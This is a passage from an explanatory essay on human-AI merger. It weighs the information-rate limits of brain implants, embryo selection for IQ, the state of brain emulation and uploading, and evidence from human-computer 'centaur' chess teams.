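Even the speaking speed Neuralink is aiming for is slower than an ordinary narrator's. The company is pursuing this goal in a trial called VOICE, which FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists as running until October 2028. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the implant has already produced speech in a patient's pre-illness voice, though the company has not yet published peer-reviewed data.

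The company Synchron threads its device through a vein in the neck to a blood vessel beside the brain's movement areas, so surgeons need not open the skull. It reported in 2024 that none of six American patients had died or become permanently more disabled because of the device in the first year. The electrodes sit further from the neurons than those implanted in the brain and pick up less detail, so patients mostly use the device for simple selections. Another company, Paradromics, reports that its implant transmits more than 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. It tested this in sheep listening to sounds, so the figure measures what the hardware can record, not how fast a person can communicate. In November 2025 Paradromics got permission for a first long-term trial in people who cannot speak.

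Complications have been common but mostly manageable. Many of the threads in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, pulled out of place. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports that 10 to 15% of electrodes still worked in Arbaugh and 39% in the second patient. The longest record comes from BrainGate, the academic programme behind the typing study. In 2023 its researchers reported on 14 people who had lived with implants for a total of 12,203 days, or about 33 years. They counted 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, but no deaths or permanent injuries caused by the device. A healthy person who can already type has much less reason to accept these risks than a paralysed person, who may gladly do so to be able to write.

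These implants restore lost function. None of the trials tested whether an implant raises intelligence. The closest is a 2018 study in which researchers stimulated the hippocampus, a region essential to memory, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there. Their scores on a picture-memory task rose by about a third. But epilepsy often damages memory, and remembering pictures is a small part of intelligence.

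Arbaugh's case also bears on Musk's bandwidth problem. According to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, he reached 9.51 bits a second with only 15% of his electrodes active. If he could get close to mouse speed with so few, adding electrodes may not make a person much faster.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, think the brain itself is the limit. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. They calculate such rates from the number of different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys.

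An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and each letter carries only about 1 bit on average, compared with 5 or 6 bits if all the dozens of keys on a keyboard were equally likely. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when copying random letters, which suggests that they depend on this predictability.

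Zheng and Meister cite blindfolded Rubik's cube solving as evidence that slow fingers, which Musk would blame, are not the main limit on how fast people process information. Competitors study the cube first and turn it afterwards, so their timings separate taking in information from acting on it. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In a recent world record, the competitor looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second, and took slightly longer to solve it. If hands were the main bottleneck, looking should have been far quicker than solving.

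Other feats give similar figures. A champion who memorized the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and one who memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits a second.

The senses carry information much faster. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, so the brain discards all but about one part in 100 million of what reaches it. A single neuron in the cortex can carry about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person. Zheng and Meister do not know why people are so slow, but part of the reason seems to be that they pursue only one line of thought at a time. Chess grandmasters, for instance, consider possible moves one after another, though anyone who could examine a hundred at once would have an enormous advantage.

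If this is right, most of the capacity of a faster link between brain and computer would go unused. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict he would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits a second.

### Is the limit real?

The figure of 10 bits a second is rough and contested. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes the dispute and cites measurements of about 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. Zheng and Meister list the same measurements, but put listening to English at 13. Much of the difference between 13 and 39 probably comes from how thoroughly each method removes what a listener could have guessed. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives a lower figure of 3 to 4 bits a second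 for the capacity to select and prioritize information. Even if the true figure were 40, a fast implant would add little, since ordinary speech already runs at that rate.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the estimate leaves out unconscious control of the body. Someone who trips on a kerb makes dozens of rapid unconscious corrections, and counting those would give a much higher rate. But he told The New York Times (2024) that he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. His objection gives some hope that implants could let patients control a robotic body gracefully, but not that they could let people think like an artilect.

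In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, accepts that thought is slow but still defends fast implants. He compares reading the brain to photographing a number plate. The number is only a few characters, but a camera with eight pixels couldn't capture it. An implant likewise needs a lot of raw data to extract a slow decision. He also points out that people want more from life than efficient decisions. Someone who has lost their sight may want to see their children's faces again, and a spoken description would be a poor substitute.

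Both points are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but neither supports Musk's case, as Angle acknowledges. He thinks the slow rate undermines the idea that people could transcend their bodies by connecting to machines.

The most useful reply for the merger position is that nobody has measured the speed of thought without the body's involvement. All of Zheng and Meister's figures come from people who used their eyes, ears, hands or voices. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, allows that there might be a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that an implant could tap, and calls its size an empirical question. He doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster, because brains evolved to control bodies. Mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, but their main rhythms stayed at similar frequencies, perhaps because muscles kept working at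 similar speeds.

Jiang also describes a limit that no decoder could remove, which is the time a person takes to decide what to say. Suppose a woman reads an annoying email and an implant detects an insulting reply forming in her mind, one of several she is considering and one she will reject a moment later. If the implant sends the insult immediately, it sends a message she did not choose, but if it waits for her choice, it can be no faster than she is. Good prediction could save her some effort, as it does on a phone, but she would still have to decide what she meant.

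These arguments concern moving information in and out of the brain. They don't rule out an implant that does new thinking of its own, perhaps by following a thousand lines of thought while the brain follows one. Zheng and Meister's puzzle makes this a little more plausible, because the brain seems to have plenty of neurons for parallel thinking and nobody knows what prevents it. But no one has a design for such an implant. If one worked, nearly all of the person's thinking would soon be electronic, which would raise the same doubts about the person's survival as uploading.

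### What would the brain be for?

Chalmers expected people to give up their biological core because a slow brain may have no useful place in a fast machine. If someone's electronic half made choices at 10,000 bits a second and their neurons at 10, waiting for the brain each time would waste 99.9% of the machine's speed. Zheng and Meister expect roads to be redesigned one day for machines that process thousands of bits a second, and advise people to stay off those roads, just as snails should avoid highways.

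One answer is that some bits matter more than others. The owner of a company might make three important decisions a year while the staff make millions of small ones, and the company still does what the owner wants. A brain could play a similar role in a merged mind, setting its goals and leaving the work to the machine.

An owner also has to understand what they are approving. Suppose the electronic half writes a million words of analysis overnight. At 240 words a minute, the owner would need about 69 hours to read it without a break. They could ask for a summary, but would then have to trust whatever wrote it.

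Kitamura (2025) presents a simple model of this difficulty in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*. In this model, the total processing power of a person with an implant can grow without limit, because engineers can always add hardware. But the information passing between brain and machine cannot exceed what the brain can handle, so the person's ability to give real consent stops growing. Once AI passes that point, the person must either fall behind or approve decisions they cannot follow. Kitamura proposes attaching extra brain tissue grown from stem cells, but thinks that the larger this tissue got, the more it would threaten the person's identity.

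The model is not based on data, and its main result follows from the assumption that consent has to take place in the biological brain. Someone who holds a psychological theory of identity might reject that assumption, because if an implant had become as much a part of a person as their memories, its judgement could count as theirs. Even on that view, the biological brain would not stay in charge, since the implant would be doing the judging.

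The owner's role also doesn't require surgery. Anyone can set goals for an AI through a keyboard and a screen, and if 10 bits a second is enough for that, an implant adds little for someone whose hands work. Using an AI this way gives a person a powerful servant without making them an artilect.

### Choosing embryos

Genetic enhancement aims to produce a better brain, so it does not require connecting a brain to a machine. The method closest to practical use is embryo selection. A couple going through IVF produces several embryos, a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each, and software adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to give each embryo a polygenic score. The couple then chooses the embryo with the highest score for a trait such as intelligence.

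The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

gain = *E* × *r* × 15 / √2

15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely scores spread, and *r* is the correlation between the polygenic score and IQ. The formula divides by √2 because embryos from the same two parents differ less than strangers do. *E* is how many standard deviations above average the best embryo in the batch is expected to be. It is about 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

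In their well-known 2014 paper *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed that the useful genetic differences between a couple's embryos had a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points and that a test could read them fully. They projected that choosing the best of ten embryos would then add 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. In the formula above, their assumptions correspond to a score that explains half the variation in IQ.

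Real scores were much worse. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting embryos with the technology of the time would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. They also found that in large families with grown children, the child with the highest genetic score for height usually wasn't the tallest. So a couple who selected an embryo this way could easily get no gain.

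Scores have improved since. In 2025 Herasight, an American company that sells embryo screening, reported a score that explained about 16% of the variation in cognitive ability, which makes *r* about 0.4. The table shows the formula's results for this figure, for the roughly 5% that scores explained in 2019, and for Shulman and Bostrom's assumption.

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 16% | Shulman and Bostrom (2014) |
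|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 18.8 |

Selecting the best of ten embryos would now add about 6.5 IQ points, a little over half of what Shulman and Bostrom projected. That would move an average child to about the 67th percentile. However, many couples have fewer than ten healthy embryos, and not every transferred embryo leads to a birth. The genetic scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the data come from Europeans. Extra embryos help less and less, since going from ten to a hundred adds only about four points.

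Shulman and Bostrom were therefore more interested in a method that would not require waiting for each generation to grow up. Scientists would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again, all in the laboratory. They estimated that ten rounds could add up to 130 IQ points. That would be far outside the range of existing people, and nobody knows whether genetic effects would keep adding up at that level or how else the selected genes would affect the child. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but as of late 2025 nobody had done this in humans.

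### Editing embryos

Editing embryos could in principle go further than selecting among them, because it is not limited to the variants the parents carry. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later, and He Jiankui went to prison. The editing was imprecise, and cells in the same embryo can end up with different changes.

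He Jiankui was trying to disable a single gene, but intelligence involves thousands of variants, most with tiny effects. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 20 points would take 100 successful edits, and more if some of the edited variants were only located near the ones that affect intelligence. Each additional cut in the DNA also adds to the risk of damage. It is hard to see how anyone could test the result safely, since the first subject would be a child.

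The law is another obstacle. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering trials that would create babies from edited embryos, and many other countries prohibit such trials. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Preventive has nevertheless raised about $30 million from backers including Altman to study embryo editing. The company says its aim is to prevent disease.

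### One generation

If a couple chose the best of ten embryos in December 2026, the child would be born in the autumn of 2027 with an expected gain of 6.5 IQ points, and would turn 20 in 2047. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by that year.

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, task length would more than double during the pregnancy. Over the following 20 years it would double 34 times, growing by a factor of about 17 billion, though the trend is unlikely to continue for that long. Even if progress slowed to one doubling every two years, task length would still increase about a thousandfold by the time the child turned 20.

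Task length and IQ are different scales, so these figures don't measure how far ahead the machines would be. They do show that machines can be improved more often than people can. Developers can train a new model every few months and correct its faults in the next one, while parents who select an embryo must wait about two decades to see how the child turns out as an adult.

The last 20 years show a similar pattern, with no need for forecasts. Someone who turned 20 in 2026 was six when AlexNet, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, was a breakthrough. Pugnet observes that by the time they were adults, AI systems were writing, coding, planning and increasingly acting on people's behalf.

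A surgeon could in principle fit an adult with a better implant every few years, whereas embryo selection must wait for a child to grow up. Of the two methods, only implants could improve at anything like the pace of AI, but none has yet made a healthy person smarter. Embryo selection probably can make people slightly smarter, but it could matter to the merger with AI only if AI were delayed by a generation or more.

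## Brain mapping and simulation as evidence on uploading

Uploading would avoid two limits on enhancement, the slowness of neurons and the 20-year wait for a person to grow up. But it requires a working emulation, and nobody has yet built a faithful one of any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons.

Most brain models so far are closer to simulations than to emulations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from a 2008 roadmap for the field by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. For example, a language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style well, but if asked about a childhood holiday she never wrote about, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would either remember the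 holiday or report that it had forgotten.

### Scanning a brain and learning its rules

Building an emulation has two halves: scanning a brain's structure, and learning the rules by which its neurons act and change.

To scan a brain, researchers preserve it with chemicals, then destroy it by cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, such as splitting one neuron into two. The result is a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the connections between them.

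The rules for how neurons behave have to come from recordings of living tissue. Researchers insert electrodes, or they genetically alter neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. They then adjust the equations for the model's neurons until the model's activity resembles the recording.

Nobody has recorded all of an animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons and about 80% of a young fish's brain. In mice, researchers can film about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain, about 20 times a second. That gives 20 million readings a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would give 17.2 trillion readings a second, or 860,000 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. At that pace, reaching the human figure would take another 50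 years.

Physical limits may prevent this gap from ever closing, since light scatters in deep tissue and every electrode does some damage. Researchers therefore hope to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules predict its activity, and then to work out the activity of larger brains from scans alone. Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, calls this approach speculative in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), and his plan for human brains depends on it working.

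### Why a connectome is not a mind

A connectome can be written as a table of the number of synapses, or contact points, from each neuron to every other neuron. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that this table leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes and how each neuron responds to the signals it receives. Electron microscopes show shapes but few molecules, so two synapses can look the same but work differently.

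Modellers often fill these gaps with a very simple neuron, which follows the equation

τ × d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *I*

Here *V* is the neuron's voltage, *V*₀ is its resting voltage, *I* is the input from other neurons and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used neurons of this kind to model the whole fruit fly brain. They gave every neuron the same settings and calculated each connection's strength by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error.

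This crude model still predicted which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar, so wiring alone must carry a lot of information about what a brain does. But the worm shows that wiring is not enough. Researchers used light to activate its neurons one at a time and measured the effect on the others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the paths predicted from the connectome, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond the synapse. The worm has over 300 of these signalling molecules, called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included them.

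### From worm to human

| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped | What they have modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten connectomes | 136 neurons that steer a virtual body towards food |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Images of whole brains, with tracing unfinished in 2025 | Circuits for eye movement and for holding position in a current |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | A female brain, and a male brain with its nerve cord | Every brain neuron in simple form, with feeding and grooming responses |
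| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the brain, such as 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre, or less than a millionth of the brain | 86 billion simple neurons with guessed wiring, as a test of hardware |

Scientists published the worm's connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work, so critics of emulation often ask why there is still no digital worm. The volunteer project OpenWorm has been trying to build one since 2011. Its model can crawl, but its virtual body sent no sensory feedback to the brain. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, added that feedback and zigzags towards food much as a real worm does. It covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons, and its builders checked only five against electrical recordings.

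Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. As it crawls, its head swings almost twice its own width every second, and no software can yet track the neurons through all its contortions. This is a reasonable defence, since the failure to simulate the worm may be due more to the limits of microscopy than to a problem with emulation itself. But it also means that having a complete wiring diagram for 40 years did little to make up for the missing recordings.

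The zebrafish larva may be the best test because it is transparent. In the ZAPBench project, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. They then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope, which is valuable because wiring and activity data usually come from different animals. However, the camera took only about one reading a second, and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second.

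Researchers trained software to predict this fish's brain activity, and training it on two other fish beforehand did not help. If that result holds up and human brains are similar, recordings of other people may be a poor substitute for recordings of the person being uploaded. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that a single attempt shows little about whether what software learns from one brain can transfer to another.

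The human-scale model came from Fudan University in China in 2024. It ran at 1/120 of real speed on 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run most AI. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but such scans are far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron only 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The run showed that computers can handle this many simple neurons, but it did not emulate the author's brain, because nobody had mapped its actual connections.

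### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, the head of the startup Eon Systems, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's video showed a display of flickering neurons beside a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom and then ate.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest project, in which the company connected Shiu's brain model to a virtual fly body that other researchers had built. When the body touches sugar or dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The software then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and turns their activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "turn left", using conversions that the team partly chose by hand. Controllers already trained to imitate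 real flies then move the legs. The visual activity in the video was "somewhat 'decorative'" because it had little effect on what the fly did. Learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing.

The critique *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the connectome and made the body groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk. Andregg told The Verge that uploading comes in levels. But if a simplified model with real wiring counts as a partial upload, Shiu's model was one in 2024, before Eon gave it a body.

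In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) took the criticism further by connecting a worm's brain to a fly's body. They randomly connected the fly's 148 body sensors to the worm's sensory neurons, then trained an artificial neural network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs. The fly's body walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the added network, and they say that randomly connected neurons could have replaced the worm's brain.

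Eon's fly is less arbitrary than this, since the neurons it uses for steering and feeding do those jobs in real flies. The sphinx shows that realistic walking is no evidence that Eon's connectome contributes anything, though it doesn't prove that the connectome contributes nothing. One check would be to scramble the connectome and see whether the fly still behaves properly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering and an author of the 2025 report, agreeing that the fly is "not a full blown copy".

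In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus publicized the map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) present in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. People soon posted videos of fly brains playing video games. Mineault examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said it had overlearned one song and could not play others. The new map does include the nerve cord circuits that turn the brain's commands into leg movements, which Eon's model lacked.

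### Connections that never change

Brains change as they work. A neuron fires within milliseconds, and its synapses can become temporarily stronger or weaker over the next few seconds. Lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours, and new synapses grow over days or weeks. Most large brain models include only the fastest of these processes and keep connection strengths fixed, so the models can respond to input but cannot learn.

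A frozen upload of a person might hold a sensible conversation for a few minutes. If you told it your name, it might remember it while its neurons stayed active, but it could not store it for the next day. This could still count as an emulation under the summary of the final report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), whose minimum standard requires nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring, different cell types and realistic timing, but not learning. Schons's own essay, however, lists learning as essential. A company could therefore meet the report's minimum for a human brain with an upload that few people would accept as survival.

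Learning rules are hard to discover because a scan destroys the synapses it measures, so researchers cannot watch the molecular state of a single synapse change over a week. They can grow many similar neurons in dishes, stimulate them and scan them at different times, but neurons in a dish may not learn as they do in a working brain. If every person's neurons follow much the same rules, scientists would need to discover them only once, and each new upload would then need only a scan.

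Small errors in an emulation's learning rules could matter because learning is cumulative. Suppose a rule wrongly strengthened a certain kind of synapse by an extra 1% each day. After a year, those synapses would be about 38 times as strong as they should be (1.01³⁶⁵). Real brains have processes that limit such growth, but an emulation would need accurate rules for those processes too.

Drugs give some idea of what slightly wrong rules might do to a person. Sedatives such as Valium make it harder to form new memories, and antidepressants can change how people respond emotionally, although neither quickly rewires the brain. An upload with a comparable error might wake up as the right person and then become steadily more anxious, forgetful or reckless. A test on its first day could miss this. Whether the person had survived would depend partly on how much the upload had changed.

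One reason for optimism is that people can lose a good deal of brain tissue and remain themselves. A commenter on *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* notes that artificial neural networks also tolerate noise and the removal of many connections. Another replies that such damage is mostly random, so the errors tend to cancel out, but a wrong rule in a simulation would push every synapse of a given type in the same direction. For example, about 100 micrograms of LSD is enough to transform someone's experience for hours. The first commenter answers that LSD also visibly affects small groups of neurons in a dish, so researchers could catch such errors early. That seems right for errors that act quickly, but detecting an error that takes months to show would require an experiment that lasts for months.

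### What a human emulation would take

The figures for a human emulation range from measurements to little more than informed guesses.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the largest run so far | 1/120 of real time on 14,000 GPUs | Measured, with simple neurons and guessed wiring |
| Electron microscopes for a one-year scan | About 280,000 | Scaled up from a plan for a mouse |
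| Light microscopes for a one-year scan | About 16,000 | Calculated for equipment that nobody has yet combined |
| GPUs for one emulation | About 20,000 | Calculated, assuming that fairly simple neurons are enough |
| Running cost | About $40,000 an hour | Calculated from the number of GPUs |
| Speed of an emulation | Up to about five times human speed | Calculated, never tested |
| Work remaining once AI reaches human level | A year or more | Guess |
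| First human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Schons's guess |

The scanning figure is based on a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. The report estimated that 20 electron microscopes would need about five years to image a mouse brain, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has roughly 2,800 times the volume, so imaging one would take about 280,000 microscope-years.

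Expansion microscopy could reduce this. It swells the tissue to as much as 20 times its width, so that ordinary light microscopes can make out synapses, and dyes can reveal some of the molecules that electron microscopes miss. With current methods, one microscope can image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, so it would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Some microscopes collect data 56 times as fast, but not yet in enough detail to trace neurons. If engineers could combine that speed with the necessary detail, 16,000 microscopes could image a brain in a year. At $200,000 each, they would cost a little over $3 billion, and preparing the tissue might also take 1,000 to 2,000 workers.

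People or software would also have to check the tracing. Correcting the tracing of a single mouse neuron can take a person 40 hours. Google's PATHFINDER software cuts this work by a factor of about 80, but at half an hour per neuron, checking the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still take more than 20 million people a full year. The checking must therefore become almost fully automatic, which Schons says many experts expect soon.

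Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment. He also guesses that the first complete human emulation will cost tens of billions, so he must be counting on prices to fall. The cost per neuron has already fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent projects with small animals. A $1 billion human connectome would require a cost of about one cent per neuron.

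Memory is the main constraint on running the emulation. Schons estimates that a model with fairly simple neurons needs 1 to 3 petabytes, or 1 to 3 million gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would fill between 12,500 and 37,500 of them. Schons's own figure is 20,000 GPUs. Renting those at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year, to emulate one person. Newer chips hold more, so fewer would be needed. But storing what each synapse needs to learn might double the memory, and all these figures are too low if neurons have to be modeled in much more detail.

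The speed estimate weakens one argument for merger, that uploaded people could keep up with machines because digital circuits are much faster than neurons. In every round of the simulation, each of the 20,000 chips would have to update about 4 million neurons and exchange signals with the other chips, and one second of brain time would take 10,000 rounds. At ten times human speed, each round could last only 10 microseconds, and updating the neurons alone might take 11. Five times human speed looks possible if the chips can communicate quickly enough. Chips designed for the purpose, or a simpler model that behaved the same way, could run faster, but nobody yet knows how much of a brain engineers can simplify without changing the person.

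### How soon?

When Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap for brain emulation in 2008, the roundworm C. elegans was the only animal with a complete connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons. Scientists have since mapped whole fly brains, and computers can now run crude models the size of a human brain. Scanning and hardware have advanced much faster than our understanding of the rules that govern how neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs, so nobody can say how much of the task remains.

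Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, within three to eight years, given about $100 million. He guesses a mouse will follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic and says a mouse could take 10 years longer and a human 20 to 50 years longer. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 were more cautious still and gave even odds of a human emulation by about 2125.

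AI might speed this up a great deal by taking over the tracing, designing better experiments and writing faster simulations. Schons doubts that this would transform his timeline, because brain emulation involves many steps that depend on one another and on slow physical work. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can study how they learn. Preparing the tissue for a scan takes weeks. A careful team would also want to emulate at least one mouse, and watch how it behaved over time, before destroying a human brain. If everything worked the first time, these steps might take six months after AI reached human level, but a year or more is more likely. Even that assumes billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

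A year would be very fast for neuroscience, but AI could improve a great deal in that time. Schons also gives no date for uploading a particular person. He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it would not have any particular person's memories. He describes transferring a whole identity as a further step "up the speculation ladder."

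## Studies of humans and AI working as one team

Nobody can test a merged mind yet, because no implant has made a healthy person smarter and no upload exists. The closest thing researchers can observe is a person and a computer working on the same task. If the person stops adding anything once the machine is good enough, the human part of a merged mind may become useless too.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, conceded that machines would one day outdo the brain in most kinds of thinking. He expected a "fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would do little thinking of military importance before 1980. Licklider took this to leave about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that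 the 15 might be 10 or 500.

Licklider based his hopes partly on a record he kept of his own work in 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he had a graph, he saw the answer immediately. He wanted computers to take over the preparation while people set the goals, framed the questions, judged the results and dealt with rare cases that nobody had planned for. He also described a worse arrangement, which he did not count as symbiosis. It was already common in large control systems, where the operators mainly did whatever engineers had failed to automate. In chess, symbiosis gradually turned into something like this worse arrangement.

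### Chess teams from 1998 to 2017

In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each man consulted a computer, and they tied 3–3. From 2005, online "freestyle" tournaments let any mixture of people and machines enter, and players called the mixed teams centaurs.

Two amateurs from New Hampshire won the first of eight freestyle chess tournaments, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Steven Cramton was rated 1685 and Zackary Stephen just under 1400, about a thousand points below some of the grandmasters in the event. Under the usual rating formula, a player that far behind would score about three points in a thousand games. Yet with three ordinary computers, they finished ahead of the supercomputer Hydra. They won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against a Russian grandmaster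 who had his own computers and help from a strong colleague.

The winners succeeded because of how they used chess programs, not because they were better at chess. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they explain that they usually picked up to three candidate moves, divided up the analysis and compared different programs' evaluations. They knew which kinds of position each program evaluated badly, and one of them had tested their backup opening in hundreds of online games between engines. At one point in the decisive game, nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. They moved their queen instead, because they thought it would make their opponent put his own queen on a worse square.

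Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, later used a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate 850 performances from these tournaments and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, freestyle players account for 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the engine's choice of move. But when he ranked everyone by the average size of their mistakes, the freestyle players did slightly worse than the computers. This may be partly because some of the computers had more time per game.

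The Freestyle Battle of 2014 gives a more direct comparison because some entrants let an engine play unaided. Arno Nickel (2014), the tournament's director, reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that after 18 of the 29 rounds the teams had won 24 games against lone engines, lost 13 and drawn 59, a score of 56%. The teams had played White more often, and correcting for this lowers the score to about 54%. Against Cryptic, a private engine running on unusually powerful computers, they won four, lost four and drew 22. So 17 years after Deep Blue's victory, a skilled person could still add a little to an engine's play, but better hardware and software could apparently add as much.

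Human involvement also had drawbacks. Nickel notes that people needed time to operate the programs, made slips when entering moves and sometimes interrupted an analysis that would have found the right answer. One player missed a winning queen check because his engines rated it as only a draw and he trusted that rating. His opponent saw the danger while waiting for him to move.

In 2017 Kasparov was still confident that a good operator with a computer could beat the best machine. That year an engine called Zor won the last well-funded freestyle chess event, and the best human-computer team came third. A competitor's table, posted by Ozymandias in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, gives Zor 11.5 points from 20 games and the leading teams 11 each, with most games by far drawn. Zor was also lucky to play two much weaker opponents. Ozymandias's later history of the game (2019) counts only three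 sponsored tournaments worth mentioning after 2008, so nobody can say exactly when having a human on the team stopped helping.

People remained useful a little longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd world championship with a score of plus two, where an earlier champion had managed plus twelve. One of his wins came from a clerical error. Until a few years earlier, he could still prepare moves whose purpose lay further ahead than engines could calculate. Neural-network engines have removed most of these chances, and strong events now regularly end with every game drawn. Edwards thinks the main remaining hope may be very slow manoeuvring. He tried it in the final, but his plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would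 have allowed his opponent to claim a draw.

All these draws make it hard to tell whether the human is useless or harmful. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so when both sides are nearly perfect, neither a good human idea nor a small human mistake changes the result. Scientific research has no such limit, and a small human contribution there might keep making a difference for longer.

### When a team beats its better half

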